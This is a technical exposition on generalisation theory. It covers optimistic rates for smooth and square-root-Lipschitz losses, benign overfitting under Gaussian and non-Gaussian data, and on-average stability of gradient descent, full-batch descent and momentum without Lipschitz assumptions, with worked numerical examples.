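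Nagarajan and Kolter found similar behaviour in a ReLU network trained to separate two spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and flipped its label, the network misclassified all the moved points, although its error on fresh data was small and fell as the training set size m grew.

Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem doesn't cover one-sided bounds, which limit only how far the population loss can exceed the training loss. It also leaves open whether uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularisation. But standard techniques give two-sided bounds, and Nagarajan and Kolter extend the result to PAC-Bayes bounds. Where the theorem applies, a sharper estimate of the Lipschitz constant would not fix the proof.

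### Evidence that the constant still matters

Bartlett and colleagues had reported much more favourable results. They trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with its true labels and with random labels. The network can fit both, but it can't generalise from random labels. The raw margins looked similar in the two cases. When the margins were divided by the spectral complexity and the scale of the inputs, those for random labels were clearly smaller, as the theorem would suggest.

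The normalised margins also ranked data sets plausibly. They were much larger for MNIST than for CIFAR-10. For CIFAR-100, which divides the same kind of images into 100 classes, they were about as small as for CIFAR-10 with random labels, and test error on CIFAR-100 was high. During training, the product of spectral norms kept growing after the gap between test and training error levelled off, but dividing by the margins removed this growth.

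The conflict with Jiang and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because Bartlett and colleagues changed the data while keeping the network and training method fixed, whereas Jiang and colleagues did the reverse. Spectral complexity can therefore indicate which tasks are harder for a given network even if it doesn't indicate which network will do better on a given task. Someone choosing how to train a model usually needs the second comparison, and Jiang and colleagues warn that experiments with random labels may not carry over to it.

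Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100 and observed double descent, in which the test loss rises until the network is just large enough to fit the training data, then falls as the network grows further. The largest and average slopes at the training points rose and fell with the test loss, as did the product of spectral norms. They found the same pattern with other data sets and architectures, including vision transformers, for which they could measure only the slopes at the data points.

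Their experiments with label noise on CIFAR-10 show a limit of this relationship. As they randomised more of the labels, the slope at the data rose while the network could still fit the labels, and fell once it no longer could. A network that cannot fit random labels does best by giving nearly the same prediction everywhere, which makes its slope close to zero. Its generalisation gap is small only because it does badly on both the training data and the test data.

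## Can smoothness of the loss replace a bound on its slope?

Smoothness can replace a bound on the slope in uniform convergence, provided the loss is non-negative. A smooth, non-negative loss is steep only where it is large, so if a model's average loss is small, the slope of the loss is small on most examples. Optimistic rates use this fact and become tighter as the training loss approaches zero. Smoothness replaces only the Lipschitz constant of the loss with respect to the prediction. The bound still depends on the steepness of the model itself, through the complexity of the model class.

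### The loss value in place of the Lipschitz constant

Let ĥ be the hypothesis with the lowest training loss, F* the lowest population loss in the class, and Rad the Rademacher complexity of the class on the worst possible sample. For an L-Lipschitz loss, the contraction inequality bounds the expected population loss of ĥ by F* + 2L·Rad. Srebro, Sridharan and Tewari (2010) looked for a replacement for L in *Optimistic Rates for Learning with a Smooth Loss*.

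By the self-bounding property, a non-negative β-smooth loss with value v has a slope of at most √(2βv). The average slope over new examples is then at most √(2βF(ĥ)), because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. If this could replace L, the bound would become

F(ĥ) ≤ F* + 2√(2βF(ĥ)) · Rad.

The unknown F(ĥ) appears on both sides. Solving for it gives

F(ĥ) ≤ F* + 2√(2βF*) · Rad + 8β · Rad².

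For squared loss (β = 2) and Rad = 0.01, the excess loss is at most 0.022 when F* = 0.25 and at most 0.0016 when F* = 0.

This argument is incomplete because the contraction inequality covers every hypothesis in the class, including those with a large loss and a steep slope. Srebro and colleagues therefore use local Rademacher complexity, which is computed over only the hypotheses whose average training loss is at most some r. Take two of these whose predictions differ by at most t on every training example. On each example, the squared difference between their losses is at most 2βt² times the larger of the two losses. The larger losses average at most 2r, so the root mean square difference is at most 2√(βr) · t. Within this part of the class, 2√(βr) can therefore replace a Lipschitz constant, even if a few examples have very large losses. Srebro and colleagues use covering numbers to turn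 this into a bound on the Rademacher complexity, which adds a factor of order log^1.5 n.

The resulting theorem holds for every hypothesis h at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

F(h) ≤ F_S(h) + K · [√(βF_S(h)) · log^1.5 n · Rad + β · log³ n · Rad²] + smaller terms that depend on δ.

For linear predictors with bounded norm, Rad is of order 1/√n. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the gap is then of order 1/√n in general and 1/n when the training loss is zero. The bound also improves when F* is small but not zero. Reaching an excess loss of ε takes on the order of (F* + ε)/ε² examples, compared with 1/ε² under the Lipschitz assumption. For F* = ε = 0.01, these expressions equal 200 and 10,000.

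Smoothness helps with squared loss even when the training loss is not small. If the weights have norm at most B and the targets have size at most Y, the main term of the optimistic bound is of order B√(F*/n). Since F* is at most Y², this term is at most of order BY/√n, which matches the rate in Shamir's lower bound. The Lipschitz theorem does not give this rate.

The constants in the bound are large. Srebro and colleagues state only that K is below 100,000. Using the explicit constants from their proof, with β = 1, Rad = 0.01 and 10,000 examples, the bound at zero training loss is about 69,000. Bringing it below 1 would take more than five billion examples. The theorem therefore describes how the gap shrinks with n, but is too loose to give a useful guarantee for a particular model.

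### Why the absolute loss does not get the faster rate

If a loss is Lipschitz but not smooth, the population loss can fall no faster than 1/√n with n training examples, even when some hypothesis has zero loss. Srebro and colleagues show this with an example like the following. The inputs are the 2n coordinate vectors of a 2n-dimensional space, all equally likely. Each has a target of +1/√(2n) or −1/√(2n), with signs the learner doesn't know. The weight vector that lists these targets has length 1 and zero loss. But n training examples reveal at most n of the signs, and on each of the other inputs the learner's absolute loss averages at least 1/√(2n) over the two possible signs. The population loss is therefore at least 1/(2√(2n)), or 0.0035 for n = 10,000. Under squared loss, the corresponding bound is only 1/(4n), or 0.000025.

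Smoothness doesn't remove the slower term when F* is positive. For squared loss with noisy targets, Srebro and colleagues construct problems, in a dimension that grows like √n, where the excess loss is of order √(F*/n).

Both examples require the dimension to grow with n. In a fixed dimension d, a bounded Lipschitz loss already has an optimistic rate of order d/n + √(dF*/n), up to logarithms, and squared loss achieves d/n for any F*. Smoothness matters for classes whose complexity is limited only by a bound on a norm.

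### Losses whose square root is Lipschitz

Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Uniform Convergence with Square-Root Lipschitz Loss*, argue that the natural condition for optimistic rates concerns the square root of the loss. A non-negative loss f is square-root-Lipschitz with constant κ if, for any two predictions a and b on the same example,

|√f(a) − √f(b)| ≤ κ |a − b|.

Every non-negative β-smooth loss satisfies this. By the chain rule, the slope of √f is f′/(2√f), and the self-bounding property limits the size of f′ to √(2βf). The loss cancels, which leaves

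κ = √(β/2).

For squared loss, β = 2 and κ = 1, as it should be, since the square root of s² is |s|.

The class of square-root-Lipschitz losses is larger than the class of smooth losses. For instance, the loss (|a| − y)² is not smooth when y is positive, because its slope jumps from 2y to −2y at a = 0, but its square root is Lipschitz with κ = 1. The absolute and hinge losses remain outside the class because their square roots become infinitely steep as the loss approaches zero. The class also excludes losses that grow faster than quadratically, such as s⁴, whose square root, s², has no Lipschitz constant on the whole line.

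Zhou and colleagues prove their bound for linear predictors under four assumptions:

- The features are Gaussian, with any mean and covariance.
- The label depends on the features only through k linear combinations of them, plus independent noise. The function that produces the label can be unknown and discontinuous. This is called a multi-index model.
- For every linear predictor, the fourth root of the expected fourth power of the loss is at most τ times the expected loss. This condition, hypercontractivity, excludes losses that come almost entirely from very rare examples.
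- The sets of examples on which the loss exceeds a threshold have a VC dimension of at most h. The VC dimension is a measure of how complex a family of sets is, and here it depends on k instead of the number of features.

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every linear predictor w satisfies

(1 − ε) F(w) ≤ (√F_S(w) + κC(w)/√n)².

C(w) bounds, with high probability, how much the label-independent features can contribute to a prediction on a new input. In the Euclidean norm, it is roughly ‖w‖ times the square root of those features' total variance. It depends on the learned w, so it doesn't require fixing a norm in advance.

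Suppose the training loss is 0.25 and the complexity term κ²C(w)²/n is 0.01. The right-hand side is then (0.5 + 0.1)² = 0.36, so the gap is at most about 0.11 before the correction for ε. With zero training loss and the same complexity term, the gap would be at most 0.01.

The main term has no hidden constant or logarithm, but the correction is less precise. It is of order τ√((h log(n/h) + log(1/δ))/n), which doesn't grow with the number of features. For squared loss with Gaussian errors, τ is about 3.2. With h = 5 and δ = 0.05, the explicit inequality that Zhou and colleagues use gives an ε above 1 at 10,000 examples and 0.1 only at about 5.6 million. The true correction may be much smaller, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this at ordinary sample sizes.

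### Where the square roots come from

The proof relies on the Gaussian minimax theorem, which replaces a random data matrix with two random vectors. At the cost of doubling a failure probability, it lets the proof treat the n training predictions as n fresh predictions a₁, …, aₙ with shifts u₁, …, uₙ added to them. The shifts can be chosen to reduce the loss, but their squares add up to at most C(w)². Overfitting therefore has a limited budget:

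F_S(w) ≥ min (1/n) Σᵢ f(aᵢ + uᵢ), over all shifts with Σᵢ uᵢ² ≤ C(w)².

If f is square-root-Lipschitz, a shift of uᵢ lowers √f by at most κ|uᵢ|. Taking root mean squares over the examples and applying the triangle inequality gives

√F_S(w) ≥ √((1/n) Σᵢ f(aᵢ)) − κC(w)/√n.

The average on the right is a loss on fresh examples, which is at least (1 − ε)F(w). Rearranging gives the theorem.

The same budget improves the contraction bound by removing the factor of 2 that the standard argument produces. A shift of uᵢ lowers an L-Lipschitz loss by at most L|uᵢ|, and the average |uᵢ| is at most C(w)/√n, so (1 − ε)F(w) ≤ F_S(w) + L·C(w)/√n.

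Zhou, Koehler and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Moreau Envelope Theory for High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models*, had reached the squared-loss version by another route. The Moreau envelope of a loss is

f_λ(a) = min over u of f(u) + λ(u − a)²,

the lowest total cost if moving the prediction from a to u costs λ times the squared distance. Their theorem bounds the population average of f_λ by F_S(w) + λC(w)²/n plus a small error. The envelope of squared loss is squared loss multiplied by λ/(1 + λ), so apart from the small error,

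F(w) ≤ (1 + 1/λ) F_S(w) + (1 + λ) C(w)²/n.

With the numbers above, the best choice is λ = 5, which gives 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.36 again.

The squared hinge loss has the same convenient envelope, but other losses need their own calculation, which may have no closed form. The 2023 paper avoids this calculation by proving that a non-negative loss is square-root-Lipschitz with constant κ exactly when its envelope is at least λ/(λ + κ²) times the loss for every λ. It is therefore enough to check that the square root of the loss is Lipschitz.

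### Models that fit noisy labels exactly

Zhou and colleagues' main application is benign overfitting, in which a model fits noisy training labels perfectly and still predicts almost as well as possible. Suppose y = x₁ + noise, where x₁ has variance 1 and the noise has variance 0.25. We have 10,000 training examples and 10 million irrelevant features, each with variance one millionth. Many weight vectors fit every training label exactly, and we take the shortest.

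The irrelevant features have a total variance of 10. The norm calculation in the 2022 paper bounds the squared length of the shortest vector by about 1 + 10,000 · 0.25/10 = 251. The complexity term is then 251 · 10/10,000 = 0.251. Since the training loss is zero, the population loss is at most about 0.251, again before the correction for ε, and no predictor can achieve a population loss below 0.25.

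Contraction can't give this result. The weights grow like √n, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, so the complexity C(w)/√n stays near 0.5. The squared loss has no Lipschitz constant over Gaussian inputs. Even if we could use its slope at an error of 0.5, which is 1, the standard bound would be 2 · 1 · 0.5 = 1, four times the true loss. Switching to the absolute loss doesn't help enough, because the improved contraction bound gives 0.5, while the lowest possible absolute loss with Gaussian noise is 0.40.

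Constants matter here too, because doubling 0.251 would leave no evidence that the model is close to optimal. *Optimistic Rates* (Zhou, Koehler and colleagues, 2021) made results of this kind possible by removing the hidden constant and logarithm for linear regression with Gaussian data. The bounds are also one-sided, so Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem doesn't rule them out.

The square-root condition gives a new result for phase retrieval, where the learner observes only the magnitude of each measurement. The loss is (|a| − y)², which has the kink described above. Zhou and colleagues show that the shortest weight vector that matches all the noisy magnitudes has nearly the lowest possible loss, under essentially the same conditions as in regression. Finding that vector may be computationally infeasible, so they treat it as a theoretical model. The generalisation bound applies to any linear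 predictor, whatever algorithm produced it.

In ReLU regression, the labels are never negative and the prediction is max(a, 0), where a is the model's score. The obvious loss, (max(a, 0) − y)², is square-root-Lipschitz, so the theorem applies to it. Yet a model that fits the noisy labels may not come close to minimising the expected loss. If every label is positive, fitting them exactly is the same as fitting an ordinary linear regression, which generally has a different best predictor. Zhou and colleagues' norm calculation leads to a different loss, which is (a − y)² for positive labels and max(a, 0)² for zero labels, since any score of zero or below fits a zero label. They present ReLU regression as an application to non-smooth losses, but this loss has a Lipschitz gradient, so the gain over the 2010 theorem is in the constants.

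They also cover a small family of neural networks, in which N hidden units receive the same projection ⟨w, x⟩ with different thresholds. The constant κ is the largest absolute value among the partial sums of the output weights, taken in order of threshold. If these weights alternate between 1 and −1, κ is 1 for any N, while the sum of their absolute values is N. Using κ avoids the overestimate that comes from ignoring cancellation between the weights, but only for networks that depend on a single direction in the input.

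### Between Lipschitz and smooth losses

Reeve and Kabán (2020), in *Optimistic bounds for multi-output prediction*, define a scale of conditions that runs from Lipschitz to smooth losses. A loss is self-bounding Lipschitz with constant G and exponent θ if

|f(u) − f(v)| ≤ G · max(f(u), f(v))^θ · ‖u − v‖,

where the norm is the largest difference in any one output. At θ = 0 this is the ordinary Lipschitz condition. For a single output, θ = 1/2 describes the same losses as the square-root condition, up to a factor of 2 in the constant. To see why, write the difference between two losses as the difference between their square roots times the sum of their square roots.

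Reeve and Kabán's bound on the gap is of order √(F_S · Γ) + Γ. For typical classes, Γ is of order n^(−1/(2(1−θ))), up to logarithmic factors. The table shows the resulting order of magnitude for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| θ | Example | Training loss 0 | Training loss 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | absolute loss | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 1/3 | absolute error to the power 1.5 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
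| 1/2 | squared loss | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The ordinary Lipschitz bound is of order 0.01 in every row. When the training loss is large, the optimistic bound is therefore worse for θ below 1/2 and no better in order at θ = 1/2. The Lipschitz bound can be used in those cases instead, since a bounded loss that meets the condition is also Lipschitz. For problems with zero achievable loss, Reeve and Kabán prove that, in general, no algorithm can improve on the rates in the third column by more than logarithmic factors.

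Cross-entropy, also called the multi-class logistic loss, satisfies the condition with G = 2 at both θ = 0 and θ = 1/2. Where the loss is 0.01, the θ = 1/2 version limits the slope to 0.2. The actual slope is only about 0.02, because it shrinks in proportion to the loss for confident correct predictions. This suggests that an exponent of 1 might give a better rate.

Reeve and Kabán prove that their bound is false in general for any θ above 1/2. Their counterexample is an exponential loss capped at 1, which satisfies the condition for every θ from 0 to 1. A bound with θ above 1/2 would imply faster learning than any algorithm can achieve. The limit arises because the proof of the bound uses the mean squared slope, which depends on the average of the loss raised to the power 2θ. If one example in 100 has a loss of 1 and the others have a loss of 0, the average loss is 0.01. For θ = 1, the average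 squared loss is also 0.01, but the faster rate would require it to be 0.01² = 0.0001. Losses that grow faster than quadratically also exceed this limit. For example, the slope of s⁴ is 4 times the loss to the power 3/4, so θ = 3/4.

The condition has been useful for problems with many outputs. In *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning*, Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied it to contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar inputs similar feature vectors and to separate them from k unrelated "negative" inputs. For d features, an earlier bound was of order k√(d/n). Their bound is of order √(d/n), or d/n when the loss is close to zero, and depends on k only logarithmically.

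It is less clear how often contrastive learning reaches the second regime. With feature vectors of length at most 1, the logistic loss can't fall below log(1 + k·e^(−2)). For k = 65,536, a value that Lei and colleagues cite from practice, this minimum is about 9.1. Reducing the loss to 0.01 with the same k would require feature vectors of length at least 2.8.

*Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* (2024) uses local Rademacher complexity in another setting, where each group of training examples comes with its label proportions instead of individual labels.

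### How much depends on Gaussian data

The bounds of Srebro and colleagues and of Reeve and Kabán hold for any data distribution, but their constants are large or unspecified. The sharp bounds assume Gaussian features. Researchers have often found that high-dimensional models behave as if their features were Gaussian with the same covariance, and Zhou and colleagues report experiments suggesting that their 2022 theory holds beyond the Gaussian case. But the 2023 paper contains a counterexample, based on earlier work by Shamir.

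Let x₁ be a standard Gaussian variable and h = 1 + |x₁|. The label is h², and the many remaining features are Gaussian variables multiplied by h. These features are uncorrelated with x₁, but they tend to be larger in magnitude when x₁ is far from zero. The Gaussian formula would bound the population loss of the shortest interpolating weight vector by (E h²)², or about 12.9. The formula is not valid here, because every linear predictor without an intercept has a population loss of at least E h⁴, or about 19.6.

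The formula fails because it assumes that the remaining features are equally large in every example. Where h is large, these features are larger too, so smaller weights can produce the same change in the prediction. Zhou and colleagues recover a valid bound by dividing each example's loss by h². The interpolating model is nearly optimal for this weighted loss, but not for the original one.

Barzilai and Shamir (2026) show in *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* that benign overfitting often still occurs without Gaussian features. They require independent features with sub-Gaussian tails, which fall off at least as fast as a Gaussian's. This includes features that take only the values +1 and −1. The independence requirement excludes the counterexample above. Their results cover the interpolating weight vector with the smallest ℓp norm, for any p above 1, where the ℓp norm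 is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of the absolute weights. For the Euclidean norm (p = 2), the irrelevant features must far outnumber the n examples and have a total variance far below n. In the regression example above, there are 10 million irrelevant features, n is 10,000 and the total variance is 10.

The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute weights, is different. Earlier work had proved benign overfitting for it with Gaussian features, but Barzilai and Shamir prove that with suitably scaled ±1 features, the excess loss can grow at least in proportion to log n. A theorem that controls the ℓ1 norm under Gaussian assumptions therefore can't be extended even to other well-behaved, independent features. Their proof analyses the interpolating vector directly, so it doesn't extend the square-root-Lipschitz theorem to every predictor.

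The Gaussian minimax theorem also limits the kind of model. Zhou and colleagues noted in 2022 that their formulation doesn't allow models with several outputs, which excludes multi-class classification and general two-layer networks. The distribution-free theorems can handle such models, but they help only when the Rademacher complexity is small, because at zero training loss they replace a term proportional to the complexity with one proportional to its square. In the ten-layer example from the spectral-norm bound, the main term was about 100 even at the largest possible margin, and squaring it gives about 10,000.

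## Can gradient descent be shown stable without bounded gradients?

Gradient descent can be shown stable without bounded gradients if the loss is smooth and convex. Hardt and colleagues' stability proof uses the Lipschitz constant L twice, first to limit how far two training runs move apart and then to convert that distance into a difference in loss. Lei and Ying replace L in both places with a quantity that depends on the training loss. The results are much weaker for deep networks, because their losses are neither Lipschitz nor smooth over the whole parameter space.

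### On-average model stability

Uniform stability covers the worst training set, the worst replacement and the worst test point. Lei and Ying take averages instead. Let S⁽ⁱ⁾ be the training set S with a fresh example in place of zᵢ, and let A(S) be the parameters that the algorithm returns. The algorithm is on-average model ε-stable if

E (1/n) Σᵢ ‖A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) − A(S)‖² ≤ ε².

ε limits the root mean square distance that the parameters move when one example changes. The definition doesn't involve the loss, so a second step has to connect ε to the generalisation gap.

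The parameters A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) do not depend on zᵢ, so their expected loss on zᵢ equals the expected population loss. The expected gap is therefore

E (1/n) Σᵢ [f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); zᵢ) − f(A(S); zᵢ)].

Write Δᵢ for A(S⁽ⁱ⁾) − A(S). If the loss is β-smooth, each difference is at most

‖∇f(A(S); zᵢ)‖ · ‖Δᵢ‖ + (β/2) ‖Δᵢ‖².

A Lipschitz proof would now replace the gradient norm with L. For a non-negative loss, the self-bounding property limits the squared gradient norm to 2β f(A(S); zᵢ), and these losses average to the training loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

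expected gap ≤ √(2βR) · ε + βε²/2,

where R is the expected training loss of the returned parameters. Lei and Ying state this with a free parameter, and the best choice of that parameter gives the formula above.

When β = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound at a training loss of 0.5 is 0.01005, almost exactly what a Lipschitz constant of 1 would give. At a training loss of 0, only the second term remains, and the bound is 0.00005, about 200 times smaller. This step does not require the loss to be convex.

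### How far the two runs drift apart

The other use of L concerns ε itself. Suppose the loss is convex and every step size η_t is at most 2/β. As in the proof of Hardt and colleagues, steps in which both runs use the same example cannot move them further apart. At each step, the algorithm picks the differing example with probability 1/n. The distance then grows by at most η_t times the sum of two gradient norms, and the self-bounding property limits each norm to √(2β) times the square root of a loss. Averaging over the n possible replacements turns these individual losses into the training loss, so the average distance after T steps is at most

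(2/n) Σ η_t E √(2β F_S(w_t)).

This bound has √(2β F_S(w_t)) where Hardt and colleagues have the Lipschitz constant L, and the square root shrinks as the training loss falls. The bound has to average over which example is replaced, because the training loss can be small while the loss on one unusual example stays large, and a bound for the worst replacement would have to cover that example.

The conversion to a gap needs the root mean square distance, which is larger than the average distance because the number of times that a run picks the differing example is random. In one pass with random draws, about 37% of runs never pick it and a few pick it several times. Lei and Ying's bound is

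ε² ≤ 8e(1 + T/n) · (β/n) · Σ η_t² E F_S(w_t).

An optimisation argument then bounds the training losses on the right-hand side. Suppose β = 1, some parameter vector w* of length 1 has zero loss on every example, and the algorithm makes one pass over 10,000 examples from w = 0 with a step size of 1/2. Lei and Ying's inequalities limit ε to about 0.047 and the training loss of the averaged parameters to 0.0002. The expected gap is then at most 0.0020. For the same run, the bound of Hardt and colleagues is L², which is vacuous even at L = 1.

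With T of order n, Lei and Ying bound the expected excess loss by order 1/n when the lowest population loss F* is zero, and by order 1/√n otherwise. Inserting their optimisation bound into the analysis of Hardt and colleagues gives a bound of order 1/√n at best, even when F* = 0.

These results cover least squares with unrestricted weights, where L is infinite. They are consistent with the proof that no method learns such problems under every distribution, because the bounds grow with the squared length of w*, which is very large for one of the distributions in that proof. Lei and Ying's theorem is informative only if some much shorter vector does well. The scale of the inputs still matters, because for squared loss β is twice the largest ‖x‖².

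### Losses with kinks

Smoothness keeps shared steps from pushing the runs apart. With the loss |w| and a step size of 0.1, for example, two runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.099 and 0.099, so a single shared step multiplies their distance by 99. For a convex L-Lipschitz loss with kinks, a shared step can add up to 4η²L² to the squared distance, so T shared steps of size η can separate two runs by up to 2ηL√T. With the common choice η = 1/√T, this equals 2L regardless of the number of training examples n, so the argument gives no useful bound even when n is large.

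In *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses*, Bassily, Feldman and colleagues (2020) proved lower bounds on uniform stability showing that both stochastic and full-batch gradient descent can be inherently less stable on non-smooth losses than on smooth ones. They still obtained dimension-independent generalisation bounds for several passes over the data.

Lei and Ying's analysis, from the same month, shows how smaller steps can compensate. They assume that the gradient, or the subgradient at a kink, is Hölder continuous with exponent α. Their bound on ε² then has an extra term of order

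Σ η_t^(2/(1−α)),

which again has no n in it. For the hinge loss, α = 0 and the term is Σ η_t². Lei and Ying take T = n² steps of order T^(−3/4). The squares then sum to order T^(−1/2) = 1/n, so the runs stay within about 1/√n of each other. The steps themselves add up to order T^(1/4) = √n, which is enough to bring the training loss within about 1/√n of its minimum. With 10,000 examples, this means 100 million steps, or 10,000 passes over the data.

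The table gives orders of magnitude for 10,000 examples, ignoring constants. The third column is the number of steps needed for an excess loss of order 1/√n = 0.01.

| α | Example | Steps for excess loss 0.01 | Excess loss if F* = 0 | Steps if F* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | hinge loss | 100 million | 0.01 | 100 million |
| 1/4 | absolute error to the power 1.25 | 400,000 | 0.003 | 2.5 million |
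| 1/2 | absolute error to the power 1.5 | 10,000 | 0.001 | 215,000 |
| 1 | squared loss | 10,000 | 0.0001 | 10,000 |

The 1/√n rate therefore does not require full smoothness. For α ≥ 1/2, the number of steps needed is of order n, as for smooth losses. The middle rows cover losses that are neither Lipschitz nor smooth. The first row still assumes a Lipschitz loss, because at α = 0 the Hölder condition is itself a Lipschitz condition. The result in that row extends stability proofs to losses with kinks, but it requires a very long training run.

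### Full-batch gradient descent

Nikolakakis, Karbasi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Lipschitz*, study gradient descent that uses all n examples in every step. The differing example then contributes a share of 1/n to each step instead of a full step at random times. For a convex smooth loss with step sizes of at most 1/(2β), the distance between the runs grows by at most η_t/n times the sum of two gradient norms. Squaring the total and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

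ε² ≤ (4/n²) · (Σ η_t) · (path error),

where the path error is Σ η_t E‖∇f(w_t; zᵢ)‖², the accumulated squared gradient on a single training example. The path error replaces the first L. To replace the second, they use an inequality like Lei and Ying's, with larger constants but limiting the expected gap in both directions. It contains the final optimisation error, meaning how far the final training loss is above its minimum, plus the minimum itself.

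Most of the difference between the bounds for full-batch and stochastic gradient descent comes from the randomness of the stochastic method. After 100 steps of size 1/2 with 10,000 examples, the stochastic bound on ε is of order √(Σ η_t²/n) = 0.05, while the full-batch bound is of order Σ η_t/n = 0.005. Nikolakakis and colleagues leave open whether stochastic gradient descent is less stable on non-Lipschitz losses or its bounds are loose.

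With a constant step size of 1/(2β), their bound on the expected gap is

8 (1/n + 2T/n²) · (3βD² + T·m),

where D² is the expected squared distance from the starting point to a minimiser of the training loss, and m is the expected minimum training loss. Take n = 10,000 and β = D = 1. If m = 0.25, then 100 steps give a gap of at most 0.023 and an excess loss of at most 0.053. If m = 0, the bound on the excess loss after 10,000 steps is 0.0075. The corresponding rates are 1/√n after √n steps and 1/n after n steps.

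Full-batch gradient descent takes √n steps, compared with n for stochastic gradient descent at the same rate, but each full-batch step computes n gradients. In this example, where n = 10,000, full-batch training computes a million gradients in 100 steps, while a single stochastic pass computes 10,000. Full-batch training can be faster only if the computer processes many examples in parallel.

The distance D also has to stay bounded as n grows, and it doesn't if the model fits noisy labels exactly. Suppose every predictor has a population loss of at least 0.25 but the model reaches a training loss of zero. The gap between the two losses is then at least 0.25 for every n, so for the bound to hold, D² must grow at least in proportion to n. In the regression example of benign overfitting, the squared length of the shortest interpolating vector grew at this rate. The fast rate for m = 0 therefore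 applies to problems with little noise, and a training loss of zero isn't evidence that a problem has little noise.

For non-convex losses, shared steps can push the runs apart, so Nikolakakis and colleagues use step sizes that shrink like 1/t. With η_t = 1/(2βt) and 10,000 examples, their bound on the gap is 0.21 times the initial training loss after 1,000 steps and 0.86 times after 10,000. The bound matches Hardt and colleagues' rate in T and n, up to a logarithmic factor, without a Lipschitz assumption. However, the steps are so small that, for β = 1, the first 10,000 step sizes add up to less than 5, the total of ten constant steps of size 1/2. The theorem also does not guarantee that such a run reaches a low training loss.

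If the training loss is strongly convex, each step pulls the runs toward each other and the training loss falls exponentially. The number of steps then only has to grow like log n to reach an excess loss of order √(log n)/n.

### Momentum

Neural network training often adds momentum, which moves the parameters along a decaying sum of past gradients:

w_{t+1} = w_t − η (g_t + θg_{t−1} + θ²g_{t−2} + …),

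with θ between 0 and 1. Hardt and colleagues conjectured that momentum might speed up training but harm generalisation. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable*, Lei, Wang and Yuan (2026) extend on-average model stability to this algorithm and to Nesterov's variant of it, for convex smooth losses and any θ below 1. Their bound on ε grows by a factor of order 1/(1 − θ)^(3/2).

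After one pass with θ = 0.9, the bound is about 49 times as large as without momentum, assuming equal training losses throughout. Much of this increase comes from larger total steps, because each gradient eventually moves the parameters by η/(1 − θ), or 10η, times its value. Reducing η tenfold leaves a factor of about 5. With suitable step sizes and a number of steps of order n/(1 − θ), the expected excess loss is still of order √(F*/n), or 1/n when F* is below 1/n. Momentum therefore does not worsen the rate in n, though an upper bound doesn't show whether momentum makes the gap larger in practice.

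Averaging matters even more with momentum than without it. Attia and Koren constructed a convex, smooth, Lipschitz problem on which the uniform stability constant of full-batch Nesterov momentum grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the stochastic version, Lei and colleagues show that the average distance grows at most polynomially, even if θ changes over time. The two results do not conflict, because they concern different algorithms and different kinds of stability.

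Lei and colleagues also explain why these bounds contain the training loss rather than its excess over the minimum. Using the excess would give a rate of 1/n for every smooth convex problem, which contradicts a known lower bound of order 1/√n. On noisy data, the gradients on single examples stay large even when their average is zero, so replacing one example still moves the parameters.

### Data that a linear classifier can separate

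In the bounds above, ε generally grows with training time. Schliserman and Koren (2022), in *Stability vs Implicit Bias of Gradient Methods on Separable Data and Beyond*, found a case in which it hardly does. They assume a stronger self-bounding condition,

‖∇f(w; z)‖ ≤ c · f(w; z)^(1−δ).

Smooth losses satisfy this condition with δ = 1/2. The logistic loss, for inputs of length at most 1, satisfies it with δ = 0 and c = 1, so its slope is never larger than the loss. With δ = 0, the condition holds exactly when the logarithm of the loss has Lipschitz constant c.

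The distance between runs with and without one example is then, on average over the examples, at most

(cη/n) Σ F_S(w_t),

with the training loss in place of its square root. If the training loss falls like 1/t, its square roots sum to order √T but the losses themselves sum only to order log T. The training loss does fall almost this fast on separable data, meaning that some unit vector classifies every possible example correctly with a margin of at least γ. For full-batch gradient descent on the logistic loss, Schliserman and Koren bound the expected population loss by order

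log²T/(γ²T) + log²T/(γ²n).

Their explicit inequalities for γ = 1/2, 10,000 examples and a step size of 1/2 give the following bounds.

| Steps | Training loss | Gap | Gap from the argument of Hardt and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.136 | 0.136 | 1 |
| 1 million | 0.003 | 0.31 | 100 |

The last column uses L = 1, the Lipschitz constant of the logistic loss. Schliserman and Koren also use this constant to convert distance into loss, so their proof removes only the first L for this example. They prove a second theorem that removes both, but with a worse dependence on γ.

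This result complements Reeve and Kabán's finding that an exponent above 1/2 cannot, in general, improve the rate in n. Here a larger exponent helps with the number of steps, but the rate in n is still the 1/n that smoothness already allowed.

Losses that fall more slowly have weaker bounds. If the loss falls like 1/x as the margin x grows, the bound is best after T = n steps, where it is of order n^(−1/3), or 0.05 for 10,000 examples. It becomes vacuous after about n^1.5 steps, or a million for the same number of examples. Schliserman and Koren compare this with earlier work on the classifier that gradient descent approaches after unlimited training. With the same loss, the standard margin bound for that classifier is vacuous, so stopping early improves the guarantee. Losses that fall faster than exponentially speed up optimisation, but their stability bounds are weaker because the slope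 can be many times the loss.

Separability is a strong assumption because it excludes any label noise in the population, not only in the training set. The bound also quickly becomes vacuous as γ shrinks. At γ = 0.1, the bounds in the first row of the table would be 25 times as large.

### Deep networks are not globally smooth

Replacing L with β helps only if β is finite and moderate, and for a network it may be neither. For example, a two-layer network that multiplies its input by u and then by v, trained with squared loss on the input 1 and the target 1, has the loss (uv − 1)². The second derivative of this loss with respect to u is 2v², which has no upper limit. The kinks in ReLU networks also rule out a finite β, even on a small region. Lei and Ying allow individual losses to be non-convex if the average training loss is convex, but that result doesn't avoid the problem because it assumes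 both smoothness and bounded gradients.

One reply is generalised smoothness, which lets the curvature grow with the gradient:

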